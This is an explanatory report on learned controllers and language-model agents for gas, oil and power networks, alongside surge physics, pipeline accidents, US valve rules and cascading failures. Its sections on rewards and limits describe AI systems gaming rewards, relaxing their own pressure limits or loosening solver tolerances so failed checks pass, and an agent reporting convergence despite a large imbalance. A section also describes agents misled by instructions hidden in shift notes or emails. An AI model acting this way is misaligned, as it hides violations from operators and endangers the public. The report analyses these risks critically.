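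The successful approach was to run the optimizer's own choices through a full physical calculation and add the results to the model's data. After four rounds, the settings chosen at the 1 percent tolerance caused no low-pressure days in 500 and needed only 0.7 percent more compressor work than the physical optimum. Engineers can therefore judge such a model only by checking some of the actions the optimizer picks.

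### What a learned controller is rewarded for

A learned controller does its searching during training, and what it learns depends on the reward formula. *From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller that sets the chilled-water valves that cool hotel rooms. Its reward combines comfort, energy use and how much the valve moves. It gets no reward for using less energy than the target, because it could have earned that reward by keeping the valve closed while the rooms became uncomfortable. A pipeline controller rewarded for saving compressor fuel has a similar shortcut, because delivering less gas takes less fuel.

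Ali and colleagues also had trouble learning from a building's logs, in which cooling valves are open when rooms are hot because the existing controls opened them. On some units, a simulator built from the logs reproduced this link between open valves and hot rooms instead of the valve's cooling effect. Pipeline logs could mislead a simulator in the same way, since compressors tend to work hardest when pressure is low. The hotel controller runs on 104 units in "shadow" mode, calculating valve positions without sending them, so there are no results yet for comfort or energy.

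The most relevant experiment for gas pipelines is by Guo, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Development of a dynamic control and dispatching platform*. They trained a controller for emergencies such as pressure drops, sudden valve closures and compressor failures, using over a year of records from a regional Chinese network and simulated emergencies based on them. The controller takes in pressure, flow, valve position, gas quality and a risk score, and outputs changes to pressure, flow and valve opening. The average time from an abnormal event to a completed command was 0.96 seconds, including 0.32 seconds for collecting and preparing the data and 0.41 for the controller's calculation. On a line whose readings arrive every 5 or 15 seconds, the wait for data alone would be much longer.

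The basic reward gives safety a weight of 0.6, and speed and energy 0.2 each. The weight on safety rises with the risk score, and a further penalty applies for straying from reference values. But in a weighted sum, gains in speed and energy can still outweigh a loss of safety. At the basic weights, if an action lowers the safety score by 0.1 and raises the speed and energy scores by 0.2 each, the total reward rises by 0.02 before the penalty, whereas a hard limit would rule the action out.

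Guo and colleagues emphasize a "safety retention rate" of 91.7 percent in the most dangerous of six emergency levels. This means that about one in twelve pressure and flow readings fell outside set limits. The controller had 52 violations at that level, and recovery took 25.4 minutes on average. Even at the level labeled normal, 1 percent of readings were outside the limits.

The rate also counts all violations equally, so a pressure slightly too low for a customer counts the same as one high enough to damage the pipe. Whether a pipe bursts depends on the highest pressure it reaches, not the average, so that pressure and how long it lasted would be a much better measure of safety. Guo and colleagues report the rate only for their own controller, so it is unclear whether experienced staff or a set of fixed rules would have done better.

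Unfamiliar conditions made the controller slower to recover. Without disturbances, it took 8.5 seconds to recover from an anomaly. Delaying its commands by half a second, which is mild by pipeline standards, raised that to 28.3 seconds, and a failed sensor raised it to 32.8. With noisy readings, missing readings and delayed commands all at once, recovery took 38.6 seconds and the average reward fell from 95.2 to 75.8.

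The energy results also need some caution, because the paper reports a 13.2 percent saving over a rule-based system in one comparison and 5.3 percent in another. Guo and colleagues did test the software on a working pipeline, a 12-kilometer branch line with three pressure-regulating stations. For six weeks it produced suggestions alongside the staff's own instructions, but it did not control any equipment. Neither the violation figures nor the recovery times come from live closed-loop operation.

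### An agent that reboots industrial equipment

Some agents act on the control system itself. Le and Stadler (2026), in *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems*, trained a controller to respond to hackers by resetting computers and industrial processes. A reset reboots the machine, changes its network address and renews its passwords, which locks the attacker out but can interrupt production.

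The test plant existed only in software. It had three supervisory computers and two PLCs, each controlling a water tank. Every 30 seconds the agent received six counts of data packets moving between parts of the network, but no water levels. It could then do nothing, reset one computer, reset one tank process or reset everything.

Its training penalties work like the shutdown costs discussed earlier. Resetting a tank process carries a penalty of 3 points, and leaving a tank in an attacker's control carries a penalty of 10 points per 30-second period. A reset therefore lowers the expected penalty within one period if the chance that an attacker controls the tank is above 30 percent. But the reset penalty is always 3 points, whether the tank is idle or in the middle of a process that an operator must not interrupt. At a compressor station, those two cases would be very different. Le and Stadler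 acknowledge that their work does not yet consider operational safety.

The researchers recorded 40,000 periods of traffic over 14 days to learn what attacks look like. They modeled how traffic depends on the attacker's latest action, because modeling how it depends on the full state of the plant would have taken about 100 million periods, or 95 years. The best version of the agent keeps 500 guesses about how far an intruder has got and updates them with each new set of counts. In 20 test runs against each of three types of attacker, it performed nearly as well as an agent that could see everything. It did worse on the software plant than in the simpler simulation used for training.

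Pogorelec (2026) points out in *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure* that the agent updates its guesses using a model of how the attacker behaves, and that it was tested against the same three types of attacker it was trained on. A real intruder may follow none of those patterns. The result shows that an agent can infer a good deal from six numbers if it already knows what kind of opponent it faces.

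### Language-model agents that call solvers

Language models are unreliable at long calculations, so designers have them call ordinary engineering software instead. The best examples come from power grids, such as *GridMind* (Jin, Kim and Kwon, 2025), a system built at Argonne National Laboratory in the US. A user types a request, and a planning agent assigns it to specialist agents, which run a grid solver and explain the results. Every number in the answer is supposed to come from the solver's stored output.

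Jin and colleagues tested six language models on a standard test grid with 118 connection points. In every trial, all six found the cheapest way to run the power plants within the grid's limits. A second task, naming the five lines whose loss would do the most damage, required more judgment. Five models gave the same list, with a worst overload of 137 percent. The sixth, GPT-5 Mini, listed one different line and reported a worst overload of 165 percent. There was no reference answer, so GPT-5 Mini may have found something the others missed. Even if it did, the disagreement is a problem for a control room, because a conventional program that ranked the lines by a fixed formula would return the same list every time. The answers took between 25 and 93 seconds.

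A published log from the same test grid shows a different weakness. The system reported demand of 4,242 megawatts and generation of 3,868, a gap of 373.6 megawatts, or nearly 9 percent of demand. Generation has to match demand plus losses, so at least one of those figures was wrong or incomplete. The answer still described the solution as converged, with "Good" convergence quality. It also included a warning about the gap and a note that the totals might use different definitions. A person reading the whole answer would probably stop at that warning, but a program that read only the convergence flag would miss it and continue.

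*Grid-Agent* (Zhang, Saber and colleagues, 2025) moves from analysis to action by having a language model try to repair simulated grids with overloaded lines, bad voltages or disconnected areas. One agent plans a fix, another carries it out on a copy of the grid, and a third reruns the simulation and undoes the changes if they made things worse. Four of the six models tested solved every scenario, and the two smallest solved 63 and 44 percent. Average times ranged from under 6 seconds to over 16. These models date from 2025, and current ones would probably do better.

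The agent could instantly place a battery anywhere, which made the scenarios easier than real operations, and most models did this often. A control room can only use batteries that are already installed. The weakest model almost never cut off customers' power, which may be why it failed in scenarios where nothing else would work. Whether to cut customers off is the same decision as in the case of the missing 20 percent of gas. Zhang, Saber and colleagues have not yet compared the system with standard optimizers, so there is no evidence that the language model chooses better actions than existing software.

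The checking agent can also miss errors because it tests the plan on the same simulated grid that the planner used. If that model is wrong, both agents will be wrong. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids*, a 2026 tutorial, compares such systems on whether they explicitly verify results and fail safely. It rates GridMind's approach as "implicit" and Grid-Agent's as "partial".

Designers have put most of their effort into preventing invented numbers. The similarly named but separate *Grid-Mind* (2026), which studies whether new equipment can safely connect to a grid, uses three defenses. Its instructions forbid invented numbers, the software forces the agent to use a solver for certain questions, and a final check compares the answer with the solver's output. These defenses reduce the risk of a false number, but the agent can still give the solver the wrong problem, such as a network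 with both lines open when one is closed.

Similar tools exist for process plants and pipelines. Liang, Groll and Sin (2026) connected a language model to a commercial plant simulator, where the model looks for improvements and tests them (*Large Language Model Agent for User-friendly Chemical Process Simulations*). Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) paired a language model with a real-time simulation of a working gas pipeline (*An innovative approach to optimizing real life gas pipeline operations*), but their public abstract gives no results.

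Language-model agents have a weakness that the other two methods lack, because they receive both their instructions and their data as text. A sentence in a maintenance note, an email or a tool's output can therefore change what the agent does, as if an authorized person had given an order. A false pressure reading can't act as an instruction to ignore a limit. *Agentic AI Systems in Electrical Engineering* (Ghosh and Mittal, 2025) lists this weakness among the obstacles to using such agents, along with errors that spread when one model rewrites another's text. For example, a guess in the first summary can be presented as fact by the time it reaches the last agent.

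### Eight predicted failures

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A-CPES*, give the most systematic list of what could go wrong when a language-model agent runs an energy system. The agent they consider accepts a goal, gathers its own information, decides what problem to solve, carries out the solution, delegates work to other agents and remembers what worked. The pipeline examples here are hypothetical.

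| Predicted failure | What it could look like on a pipeline |
|---|---|
| The agent gathers information across a security boundary | To explain a pressure drop, it links the control network to business email |
| Text becomes a way to give commands | A sentence in a shift note changes which valve it closes |
| It relaxes a limit without the authority to do so | It lowers a city's minimum pressure from 60 to 40 bar |
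| It picks a simulator that is not accurate enough | It uses a steady-flow model to judge a fast valve closure |
| The final state is safe but a step on the way is not | It closes the old route before the new one is open |
| It promises the same capacity twice | Two customers' backup plans rely on the same stored gas |
| Its memory turns habits into unapproved practice | It routinely runs a station at a higher pressure because that worked last winter |
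| It earns trust in normal conditions and needs it in rare ones | A quiet year persuades the company to let it handle a rupture |

These eight problems are predictions, which Zhang, Sun and colleagues call falsifiable. They explain that the few prototypes built so far act only on simulators. Their list contains no incidents or failure rates. It also leaves out most of the errors described above, because the researchers included only problems that a learned controller with fixed training and a filter on its commands would largely avoid. A company that dealt with all eight would still have to worry about wrong models and bad rewards.

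They argue that the failures follow from the agent's structure, and that a company cannot avoid them by adopting only some of the agent's functions, because an incomplete agent is ineffective. The second claim seems too strong. Leaving out functions makes an agent less useful, but it also removes some of the risks. TC Energy's compressor tool only recommends settings, and it still saves fuel. An agent with no long-term memory cannot develop unapproved habits over time, and one that makes no commitments to customers or other agents cannot promise the same gas twice.

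### When the agent changes the limit

One prediction is that an agent may respond to a problem with no solution by changing the problem's limits. In the two-line example, suppose the company's rules require full deliveries at a minimum of 60 bar. With one line closed, no setting satisfies both requirements, and a conventional optimizer stops and reports this. An agent that can rewrite the problem might lower the minimum to 40 bar, mark a fifth of the demand as interruptible, and find a solution. If the program that checks the result takes its limits from the rewritten problem, it passes the result because 40 bar meets the new minimum. Zhang, Sun and colleagues argue that this makes the violation undetectable, whereas a learned controller's violation can still be detected because the limit has not changed.

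Their argument is right for that arrangement, but the arrangement can be avoided. If the checking program reads its limits from a file that the agent cannot change, it compares 40 with 60 and rejects the plan. Grid-Agent already works roughly this way. Its agent can operate switches, add batteries and cut demand, but none of its actions changes a voltage limit or a line's rating. GridMind is closer to the danger, because its agent may adjust the solver's tolerances when a result fails its checks. These tolerances set how much numerical error a solution may contain. Loosening them relaxes a standard of accuracy, not a safety limit, but it can also turn a failed check into a passed one.

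The problem is also older than language models. In the test by Adebiyi and colleagues, the optimizer used a learned estimate in place of the physical pressure limit. All 500 schedules satisfied the estimate, but 71 percent broke the real limit. The researchers found this only because they checked the schedules against the original physics. Engineers also often give optimizers "soft" limits, which the software may break for a penalty so that it always returns an answer. An engineer sets that penalty in advance and colleagues can review it, whereas a language-model agent could relax a different limit each time.

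A protected file of pressure limits would not prevent every failure. An agent could reclassify a hospital's gas supply as interruptible, which would allow it to be cut off, while every pressure in the network stayed within limits. So customer priorities need the same protection as the pressure limits.

Relaxing a limit is sometimes right, since a city with gas at 40 bar may be much better off than one that loses half its supply. Zhang, Sun and colleagues suggest that the company approve in advance which limits an agent may relax, with a separate veto over the problems the agent sets itself. For any other limit, the agent should report the conflict to the control room, where a person has to choose whether the remaining line delivers half the usual flow at 60 bar or 80 percent at 40 bar.

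## What a valve or compressor command does to the pipe

Closing a valve can damage a pipeline even when it is the right response to a leak. A 50-kilometer (31-mile) oil line half a meter across holds about 8,300 metric tons of moving oil. When a person or an AI agent closes a valve on that line, the oil has to stop, which raises the pressure. How high the pressure goes depends on how quickly the valve closes and what the pumps are doing.

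### Stopping a moving column of oil

Suppose a valve at the far end of the line shuts instantly. The oil next to it stops, and the oil behind runs into it, compresses slightly and stops too. The boundary between stopped and moving oil travels back up the pipe at the wave speed, a. In a short time t, it stops a length of oil a × t, which has a mass of ρ × A × a × t, where ρ is the oil's density and A is the pipe's cross-sectional area. If the oil loses speed Δv, it loses momentum equal to that mass times Δv. The extra pressure Δp supplies the force that stops it, Δp × A, for the time t. Setting the two equal and canceling A and t gives

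Δp = ρ × a × Δv

This is the formula used earlier for the pressure drop from a sudden leak, without the minus sign. For oil with a density of 850 kilograms per cubic meter, a wave speed of 1,100 meters a second and a flow of 1.5 meters a second, the pressure rises by about 1.4 megapascals (14 bar, or about 200 psi) above its earlier level. US rules let the pressure in a liquid line exceed its limit by up to 10 percent during a surge. On a line limited to 70 bar, that allows an extra 7 bar, half of this surge. If a section were already running near its limit, the surge would push it past the allowed pressure.

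An instant closure is unrealistic, but a fairly slow one can be just as bad. The pressure wave travels to the other end of the line, where a tank or pump station holds the pressure roughly steady, and reflects as a drop in pressure. The valve gets no relief until that drop arrives, after a time of

2 × L / a = 2 × 50,000 / 1,100 ≈ 91 seconds

where L is the length of the line. A valve that closes in 60 seconds therefore produces the same surge as one that slams shut. If the flow falls steadily over a longer time, the surge shrinks roughly in proportion, so stopping it over five minutes would raise the pressure by a little over 4 bar.

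Most valves don't reduce the flow steadily, though. A gate valve can travel most of the way with little effect, so in a five-minute closure, most of the drop in flow may come in the last minute. An agent that knows only the total closing time will underestimate the surge. Engineers can limit the surge by staging the closure, moving the valve quickly at first and slowly over the last part of its travel.

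Friction weakens the wave as it travels, which protects pipe further upstream. But while the oil is flowing, friction uses up much of the pump's pressure before the oil reaches the valve. Once the flow stops, that loss disappears, and the pressure at the valve keeps climbing toward the pump's pressure. On a long line, the final pressure can be well above the first jump the formula gives.

A relief valve helps by letting some of the oil keep moving. If it diverts two-thirds of the flow into a tank, the oil in the line slows by only 0.5 meters a second and the first pressure jump is under 5 bar. The valve has to open quickly, and the tank needs room for the oil.

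### Sending commands in the right order

In a planned shutdown, staff normally slow and stop the pump, wait for the flow to die down, and then close the downstream valve. If the valve closes first, the pump pushes against a closed valve until something trips it. Both sequences end with the pump stopped and the valve closed, so a simulator that calculates only steady flow would show either one as acceptable. The agent needs a transient model, which calculates how the pressure changes from moment to moment.

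An agent's commands can also take effect out of order, even if it planned them correctly. If it sends the pump and valve commands together, the valve may close even though the pump station never received its command. The agent should therefore wait for a reading that shows the flow has fallen before it closes the valve, and each step should leave the line in a state that is safe to hold if the next command fails. When rerouting, the agent should likewise confirm that the new route is open and carrying flow before it closes the old one.

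Stopping the pump first also has risks. By the same formula, a sudden trip can send a pressure drop of up to 14 bar down the line. At a hilltop where the pressure was only 10 bar, the oil would start to vaporize. When the vapor pocket collapses, the columns of oil on either side collide and cause another surge. Slowing the pump over several minutes avoids most of this. In a rupture, though, those extra minutes mean more spilled oil, so the best sequence for a planned shutdown may be wrong in an emergency.

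### Why gas lines behave differently

Gas is so much lighter than oil that stopping it causes only a small surge. At 70 bar its density is about 55 kilograms per cubic meter, and pressure waves travel through it at about 400 meters a second. Stopping a flow of 8 meters a second raises the pressure by less than 2 bar, and the compressor is usually in more danger than the pipe.

A centrifugal compressor, a common type on large pipelines, needs a minimum flow to push against a given outlet pressure. If a valve closes downstream and the flow falls too low, gas rushes backward through the machine. The outlet pressure drops, forward flow resumes, and the cycle repeats, often within a second or two. Engineers call this cycle surge, a name they also use for the pressure wave in an oil line. It can ruin seals and bearings. A dedicated local controller prevents surge by opening a valve that sends gas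 from the outlet back to the inlet. An agent working through SCADA is far too slow to do this, and it should be unable to change the controller's settings.

If the compressor keeps running against a closed valve, it packs gas into the pipe between them. In the earlier example of a 50-mile section, with 1 billion cubic feet a day flowing in and nothing flowing out, the average pressure rises by about 5 psi a minute and uses up a 100 psi margin in 20 minutes. If the closed valve is only 5 miles from the compressor, this takes two minutes. An agent therefore needs to check which section the gas is packing into before it relies on linepack to give it time to respond.

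On the other side of the valve, customers drain the pipe at a similar rate. Low pressure can put out pilot lights and burners, and restoring the gas may then release it unburned in homes whose appliances lack a working shutoff. Gas companies often have to visit each building to close the meter before restoring the gas, then relight the appliances. Customers may wait days for service even though an agent can reopen the valve in minutes.

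### Forty-one closures before Bellingham

An automatic valve contributed to the 1999 gasoline pipeline rupture at Bellingham, Washington, though AI had no part in it. The NTSB's report, *Pipeline Rupture and Subsequent Fire in Bellingham, Washington, June 10, 1999* (2002), describes how the valve endangered one part of the system while protecting another.

Six months earlier, the Olympic Pipe Line Company had opened a terminal called Bayview. Its piping could take 740 psi, much less than the line feeding it could. A control valve throttled the incoming gasoline to keep the pressure near 600 psi, and a relief valve behind it could divert the excess into a tank. If the pressure inside still reached 700 psi, a block valve at the inlet closed in about 60 seconds, which protected the terminal but blocked the gasoline arriving from upstream.

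The relief valve was unreliable. The manufacturer had supplied it set to open at 100 psi, far below the pressure Olympic needed. Employees swapped its spring for what turned out to be an identical one and tightened it so the valve would open at 700 psi. In laboratory tests after the accident, the valve stayed shut at nearly 800 psi. Olympic had also not carried out a surge analysis since 1991, so nobody had calculated how the new terminal would affect the line.

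Soon after 3 p.m. on the day of the accident, a control room operator began switching deliveries from one terminal to another. Pressure rose, as it usually did, and the operator tried the standard remedy of starting a second pump downstream at Woodinville. The SCADA computer failed to carry out the command. The NTSB concluded that the likely cause was a colleague adding records to the computer's live database. The operator phoned an electrician at another station and had a pump there shut down by hand, but pressure inside Bayview still triggered the block valve.

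Pressure just upstream of the valve rose from 215 to 1,494 psi in about a minute. The surge formula can't account for a rise that large, because the gasoline would have had to be moving at around 11 meters a second. Most of the rise probably came from the upstream pumps, once friction was no longer reducing their pressure. The 60-second closure was still abrupt, because a pressure wave would have needed about 67 seconds to travel from the valve to the rupture, about 23 miles upstream according to an NTSB press release, and back.

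The pipe broke where excavation machinery had gouged it during construction work in 1994, removing about a fifth of the wall's thickness. The investigators concluded that an undamaged pipe would probably have survived. An agent that took its pressure limit from the pipe's original design would have had a limit too high for that spot.

Staff restarted the line about 45 minutes later with a supervisor's approval, and about a third of the roughly 237,000-gallon spill came out during the restart. The gasoline ran into a creek and caught fire. Two ten-year-old boys and an 18-year-old man died.

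The block valve had closed 41 times in the six months before the accident, and on 13 of those occasions the upstream pressure passed 1,000 psi. Olympic did not treat the closures as abnormal, because the valve was doing what its designers intended. But each time, staff had managed to keep the pressure down. A controller trained on logs of those closures could easily learn to treat closing the valve as safe, when it had been safe only because staff compensated for it.

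On June 10 the automatic closure still worked, but the compensating commands did not. An AI agent sending commands through the same computers could not have compensated either. But it could have done better by checking that the Woodinville pump responded before it switched deliveries. The computers had been logging errors for about seven minutes by the time the old delivery ended, but nobody had told the operator.

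### Sensors on an abandoned main

The NTSB's *Overpressurization of Natural Gas Distribution System, Explosions, and Fires in Merrimack Valley* (2019) describes an accident in Massachusetts on September 13, 2018, in which automatic equipment worked correctly but used readings from the wrong pipe. This accident did not involve AI either.

Columbia Gas of Massachusetts supplied homes there at about half a psi. Fourteen regulator stations fed this network from lines at about 75 psi. A regulator opens when downstream pressure falls and closes when it rises. It measures that pressure through a small tube called a sensing line. Each station had two regulators in series, so the second could hold the pressure down if the first failed.

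The company was replacing an old cast-iron main with a plastic one. At the Winthrop Avenue station, the sensing lines for both regulators were still attached to the old main. Shortly before 4 p.m., a crew half a mile away cut the old main off from the network. Pressure in the old main began to drop, and both regulators opened to restore it. The gas went into the new main, which fed the homes, so the pressure at the sensing lines kept falling and the regulators kept opening until they were fully open. Fires and explosions damaged 131 buildings. One person died, and 22 people went to the hospital.

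The regulators passed their tests afterward, and the crew had followed its instructions. The instructions didn't tell the crew to move the sensing lines before abandoning the main. Some staff knew the lines had to be moved, but investigators found no work order for it. A 2015 company notice had warned that a regulator with a blocked or broken sensing line would open further and could cause a catastrophe. Its precautions applied to digging within 25 feet of a station, and this crew was more than 2,000 feet away. An almost identical accident had happened in El Paso, Texas, in 1977.

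A learned controller connected to those sensing lines would probably have made the same mistake. The readings were recent, accurate and within a normal range at first, so the usual checks for stale or impossible data would have passed them. A better check compares the reading with the command, since opening a regulator should raise the pressure it measures. If the pressure keeps falling, the controller should stop opening the valve and fall back to a safe flow, because either the pipe has broken or the sensor is in the wrong place.

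The accident is also an argument for more automatic action. Sensors elsewhere in the network picked up the rise in pressure, which the company's SCADA system recorded at 3:57 p.m., and the first alarm sounded at 4:04. Staff in Ohio called a technician two minutes later but could not control the gas remotely. At 4:30 a technician at Winthrop Avenue heard gas rushing through the regulators and cut the flow. A simple automatic shutoff using pressure readings from the new main could have stopped the gas much sooner. The NTSB recommended that PHMSA require protection that a single mistake or equipment failure cannot defeat, and Columbia's parent company, NiSource, said it was installing automatic pressure-control equipment on all its low-pressure networks.

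### The US rule on rupture-mitigation valves

US regulators have worried more about valves that close too late. PHMSA's *Pipeline Safety* (2022), the rule on "rupture-mitigation valves", cites the 2010 gas pipeline explosion in San Bruno, California, where the company took 95 minutes to isolate the broken section while the fire burned.

The rule applies to newly built and entirely replaced pipelines at least 6 inches across, according to the National Academies' *Ensuring Timely Pipeline Shutdowns in Emergencies* (2024). Companies must be able to isolate a rupture within 30 minutes, and must install these valves if they have no other way to do it. Earlier rules let a company decide from its own risk analysis whether a fast-closing valve was worthwhile.

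PHMSA's *Pipeline Safety* (2026) also sets out narrower provisions that apply only to lines installed after April 10, 2023, in more sensitive places. For gas, those places are the more heavily built-up areas and other "high-consequence areas", where a failure could do the most harm. For oil and other liquids, the provisions cover lines that run through such areas or could affect them.

Older pipelines fall outside the rule unless the company entirely replaces a section. The NTSB wanted existing lines included, but PHMSA (2020) said it was barred from applying the requirement to existing valves. If a company puts an AI agent on an old line, many of the valves may therefore still need someone to drive out and turn them.

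The time limit also starts when the rupture is identified, which can be well after it happens. The Louisiana Administrative Code's *Transmission Lines*, which reproduces the federal wording for gas, requires full closure as soon as practicable and within 30 minutes of "rupture identification". At San Bruno, the company isolated the line 21 minutes after staff confirmed the failure. At Marshall, the valves closed about a minute after the phone call that finally convinced the control room, and at Bellingham about two minutes after the command. Counted from those moments, all three closures would have met the limit. Most of the delay came from failing to recognize the rupture, which a faster valve cannot fix.

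PHMSA's draft included a 10-minute deadline for identifying a rupture. Industry groups including GPA Midstream (2020) asked the agency to remove it and to allow extensions of the closure limit in some situations. A strict identification deadline would push companies toward automatic decisions, which bring the problem of false alarms. Without one, a company can meet the closure limit even if its staff spend hours dismissing evidence of a rupture.

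Companies may use automatic or remote-controlled valves, or another technology that performs as well. An automatic valve works even if the link to the control room has failed, but a compressor trip or a jump in demand can trigger it when there is no rupture. Automatic valves have shut down undamaged pipelines and failed to respond to real breaks. A remote-controlled valve lets someone compare readings from several places before closing it, but it depends on that person's judgment and on a working SCADA system.

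An AI agent could combine the two by checking readings from the whole line and closing the valve itself. A false closure would still cut off customers or send a surge through a healthy oil line, so the agent would need to identify the rupture correctly as well as quickly. On an oil line, it can stop the pumps at once and close the valve over five minutes, which avoids most of the surge and is well within the 30-minute limit. Companies can plan to leave a valve open for longer if they show PHMSA that closing it would endanger the public.

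Closing the valves does not stop the release immediately, because the gas or oil between them can still escape. The Alabama Public Service Commission (2023) gives the maximum distance between gas valves as 8 miles in the most built-up areas and 20 miles in the least built-up. A 20-mile section of the example pipe holds about 44 million cubic feet of gas.

In April 2026 PHMSA proposed giving companies 90 days instead of 14 to make these valves operational after putting a new or replaced section into service. It said that bad weather, late equipment and the work of connecting valves to SCADA made the shorter deadline hard to meet. The proposal would leave the 30-minute closure limit unchanged. PHMSA expects no harm to safety and estimates savings of $20,877 a year. A companion proposal would cut inspections of main valves on liquid lines from twice a year to once (Hainline, Olenchuk and Kim,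 2026, *PHMSA Issues Multiple Rulemakings to Update, Clarify, or Amend the Federal Pipeline*). Comments on both proposals closed on June 23, 2026. Public listings in early September still showed the 90-day change as a proposal.

If PHMSA adopts that change, a new section could carry oil or gas for up to three months before its emergency valves work. An agent would need a list of the valves that don't work yet, because a plan to isolate a leak with one of them would fail when the agent sent the command.

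## How one control action spreads through connected networks

A valve can close slowly enough to avoid damaging its own pipe and still cause a failure far away. The oil or gas it blocks must go elsewhere, to equipment that may have little spare capacity. If the pipeline supplies a power plant, the closure can shut the plant down and leave the electricity grid short of power. Other automatic devices also respond to the change, and if many respond the same way at once, they can do more damage than the original fault. Any of these effects can start a cascade, in which each failure or protective action overloads or disables the next part of the network.

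Cascades are easiest to study on power grids, where instruments record them to the millisecond. The three cascades described below involved people and fixed automation, and no AI agent was in control.

### Overloads that move to the next line

Suppose three parallel power lines each have a capacity of 100 units and each carry 70. When one fails, its power shifts to the other two without any command, and each then carries 105. A line can bear a small overload for a while because the wire takes time to heat up. Eventually a protective relay, a device that disconnects equipment when a reading passes a set limit, trips one of the two lines. The last line then gets all 210 units and trips too, which stops the flow entirely.

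Cutting 10 units of demand as soon as the first line fails keeps the other two lines from tripping, because together they can carry 200. Once the second line has tripped, only 100 units can get through, so someone has to cut 110 before the last line trips.

If each line had carried 66 units at the start, any two could have absorbed the loss of the third with no cut. The difference between 66 and 70 is about 6 percent of the flow, and CruxOCM's executives promise that closed-loop pipeline automation will raise throughput by more than that. An agent rewarded for throughput will use up this kind of margin unless its limits require the network to survive the loss of a line.

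Parallel gas pipes fail more slowly than parallel power lines. When one pipe fails, the other has to carry more gas, but it doesn't trip as an overloaded power line can. Instead, the pressure at its far end drops, and linepack (the gas stored in the pipe) delays that drop. An agent controlling a gas network therefore usually has time to choose which customers to cut off. But if it cuts off a gas-fired power plant, the shortage spreads to the power grid, which may have only seconds to respond.

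### Texas, 2021: cutting power to the gas supply

Gas-fired power plants need gas, and gas wells, processing plants and some compressor stations need electricity, so a shortage in either network can come back to where it started. Suppose every 100 megawatts (MW) of power cuts disables enough gas equipment to take out another 20 MW of generation. An initial loss of 1,000 MW then causes further losses of 200, 40, 8 and so on, for a total of

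1,000 / (1 − 0.2) = 1,250 MW

If the figure were 60 MW instead of 20 MW, the total would be 2,500 MW. At 100 MW or more, the losses would keep growing until something else stopped them. These numbers are illustrative, and the real figure depends heavily on which customers the grid disconnects.

*The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), by the US energy regulator FERC and the grid reliability standards body NERC, describes minute by minute how power plants across Texas failed in extreme cold early on February 15. The grid's frequency, normally 60 hertz, falls when demand exceeds generation. At 1:20 a.m., the state's grid operator, ERCOT, ordered local utilities to cut off customers using 1,000 MW. It ordered another 1,000 MW cut at 1:45, but five generators supplying 1,712 MW failed between 1:44 and 1:49.

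At 1:51 the frequency fell below 59.4 hertz. This started a nine-minute timer on protective relays at plants supplying about 17,000 MW, more than a quarter of the state's output at the time. Losing those plants could have blacked out the entire Texas grid. ERCOT had just ordered a further 3,000 MW of cuts, and it added 3,500 MW at 1:55. The frequency climbed back above 59.4 hertz after 4 minutes and 23 seconds. By 2:00 the orders totaled 10,500 MW.

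Fixed automation did little to stop the fall in frequency. Relays on customers' circuits were supposed to cut demand automatically at 59.3 hertz, but the frequency bottomed out at 59.304 hertz, and relays cut only about 276 MW. A frequency of 59.35 hertz would be low enough to keep the plants' timers running but too high to trigger most of the automatic cuts. People intervened with about half the time on the timers remaining.

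An AI agent could probably have ordered larger cuts sooner, and so could a much simpler program that tracked grid frequency and generator losses. Choosing which customers to cut was harder, and ERCOT left that to local utilities. Most of the gas production and processing facilities that FERC and NERC surveyed were not on the utilities' lists of critical customers, so a fast agent using those lists would have cut power to the same facilities sooner. With good data on which circuit fed which gas plant, the agent could have compared thousands of combinations of cuts, which control-room operators could not have done at 1:50 a.m.

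The feedback through the gas network made the shortage worse but was not its main cause. Freezing and other weather problems accounted for 58 percent of the fall in gas production, and loss of power accounted for 23.5 or 21.5 percent (the report gives both figures). Storm damage caused some of those power losses, and the share due to deliberate cuts is unknown. Of the gas-fired generating units that had trouble getting fuel, 60 percent had already failed or reduced output before ERCOT ordered any cuts.

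Many pipeline companies told investigators that they had met all their firm commitments, but only 29 percent of the gas-fired units with fuel-related outages had firm contracts for both the gas and its transport. An agent that followed a pipeline's contracts exactly could therefore have left many power plants without gas during a grid emergency.

The cuts reached 20,000 MW by 7 p.m. and lasted nearly three days. They were so large that utilities struggled to rotate them among neighborhoods, and some people had no power for as long as four days. At least 210 people died, and most of the deaths had some connection to the outages. Operators also had to disconnect some circuits that they normally reserved for automatic cuts, so those circuits could not have helped if the frequency had plunged again. An agent that chooses which customers to cut off needs a rule protecting that reserve, or it will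 gradually use up the circuits available for automatic cuts.

A Texas law passed that June requires state agencies and ERCOT to map the electricity supply chain, including the gas facilities it depends on.

### Two agents and one spare line

Cascades can also start when several agents act on the same information. Suppose a line connecting two pipelines has 30 units of spare capacity. Each pipeline company's agent is looking for another route, sees that 30 units are free, and sends 25. The line receives 50 units, 20 more than it has room for, although it could have handled either agent's 25 alone.

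The agents may then overcorrect. Each reads an overload of 20 and cuts its flow by 20, which leaves 10 units on the line. Each then reads 20 units of spare capacity and sends 20 more, which brings the line back to 50. They could repeat this until someone intervened.

With reservations, an agent has to book capacity before using it. The first agent books 25 units, and the second finds only 5 left and must find the other 20 elsewhere. Gas customers' nominations already work in a similar way, on a timescale of hours. However, an agent can crash after booking and leave the line empty but unavailable. Giving each booking an expiry time frees the capacity, but the booking might expire while the gas it covers is still flowing. A simple booking system also serves whoever asks first, which may be a factory rather than a hospital.

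With staggered timing, agents don't need to share records. One agent acts, and the other waits and then takes a new reading. The wait has to be longer than the delay in the data. If readings arrive every 15 seconds and the second agent waits only 10, it may still see the old reading of 30 units free. Every agent added to the queue makes the last one wait longer, even if that agent has the most urgent problem.

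A shared coordinator would receive both requests and divide the 30 units according to agreed priorities. This makes the best use of the line, but a wrong capacity figure or a broken communications link would affect both companies. One remedy is to give each agent a fixed share of 15 units to use whenever it loses contact with the coordinator. Together, the two shares can't overload the line, though some capacity goes unused if only one company needs it.

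### Virginia, 2024: data centers that counted to three

On July 10, 2024, data centers in Northern Virginia all disconnected from the grid in response to the same fault. NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* traces the fault to a lightning arrester that failed on a 230-kilovolt transmission line at about 7 p.m. Protective equipment disconnected the line and then tried to reconnect it three times from each end, because many faults clear by themselves. This fault was permanent, so the attempts produced six short circuits in 82 seconds. Each one pulled nearby voltages down to between 25 and 40 percent of normal for 42 to 66 milliseconds.

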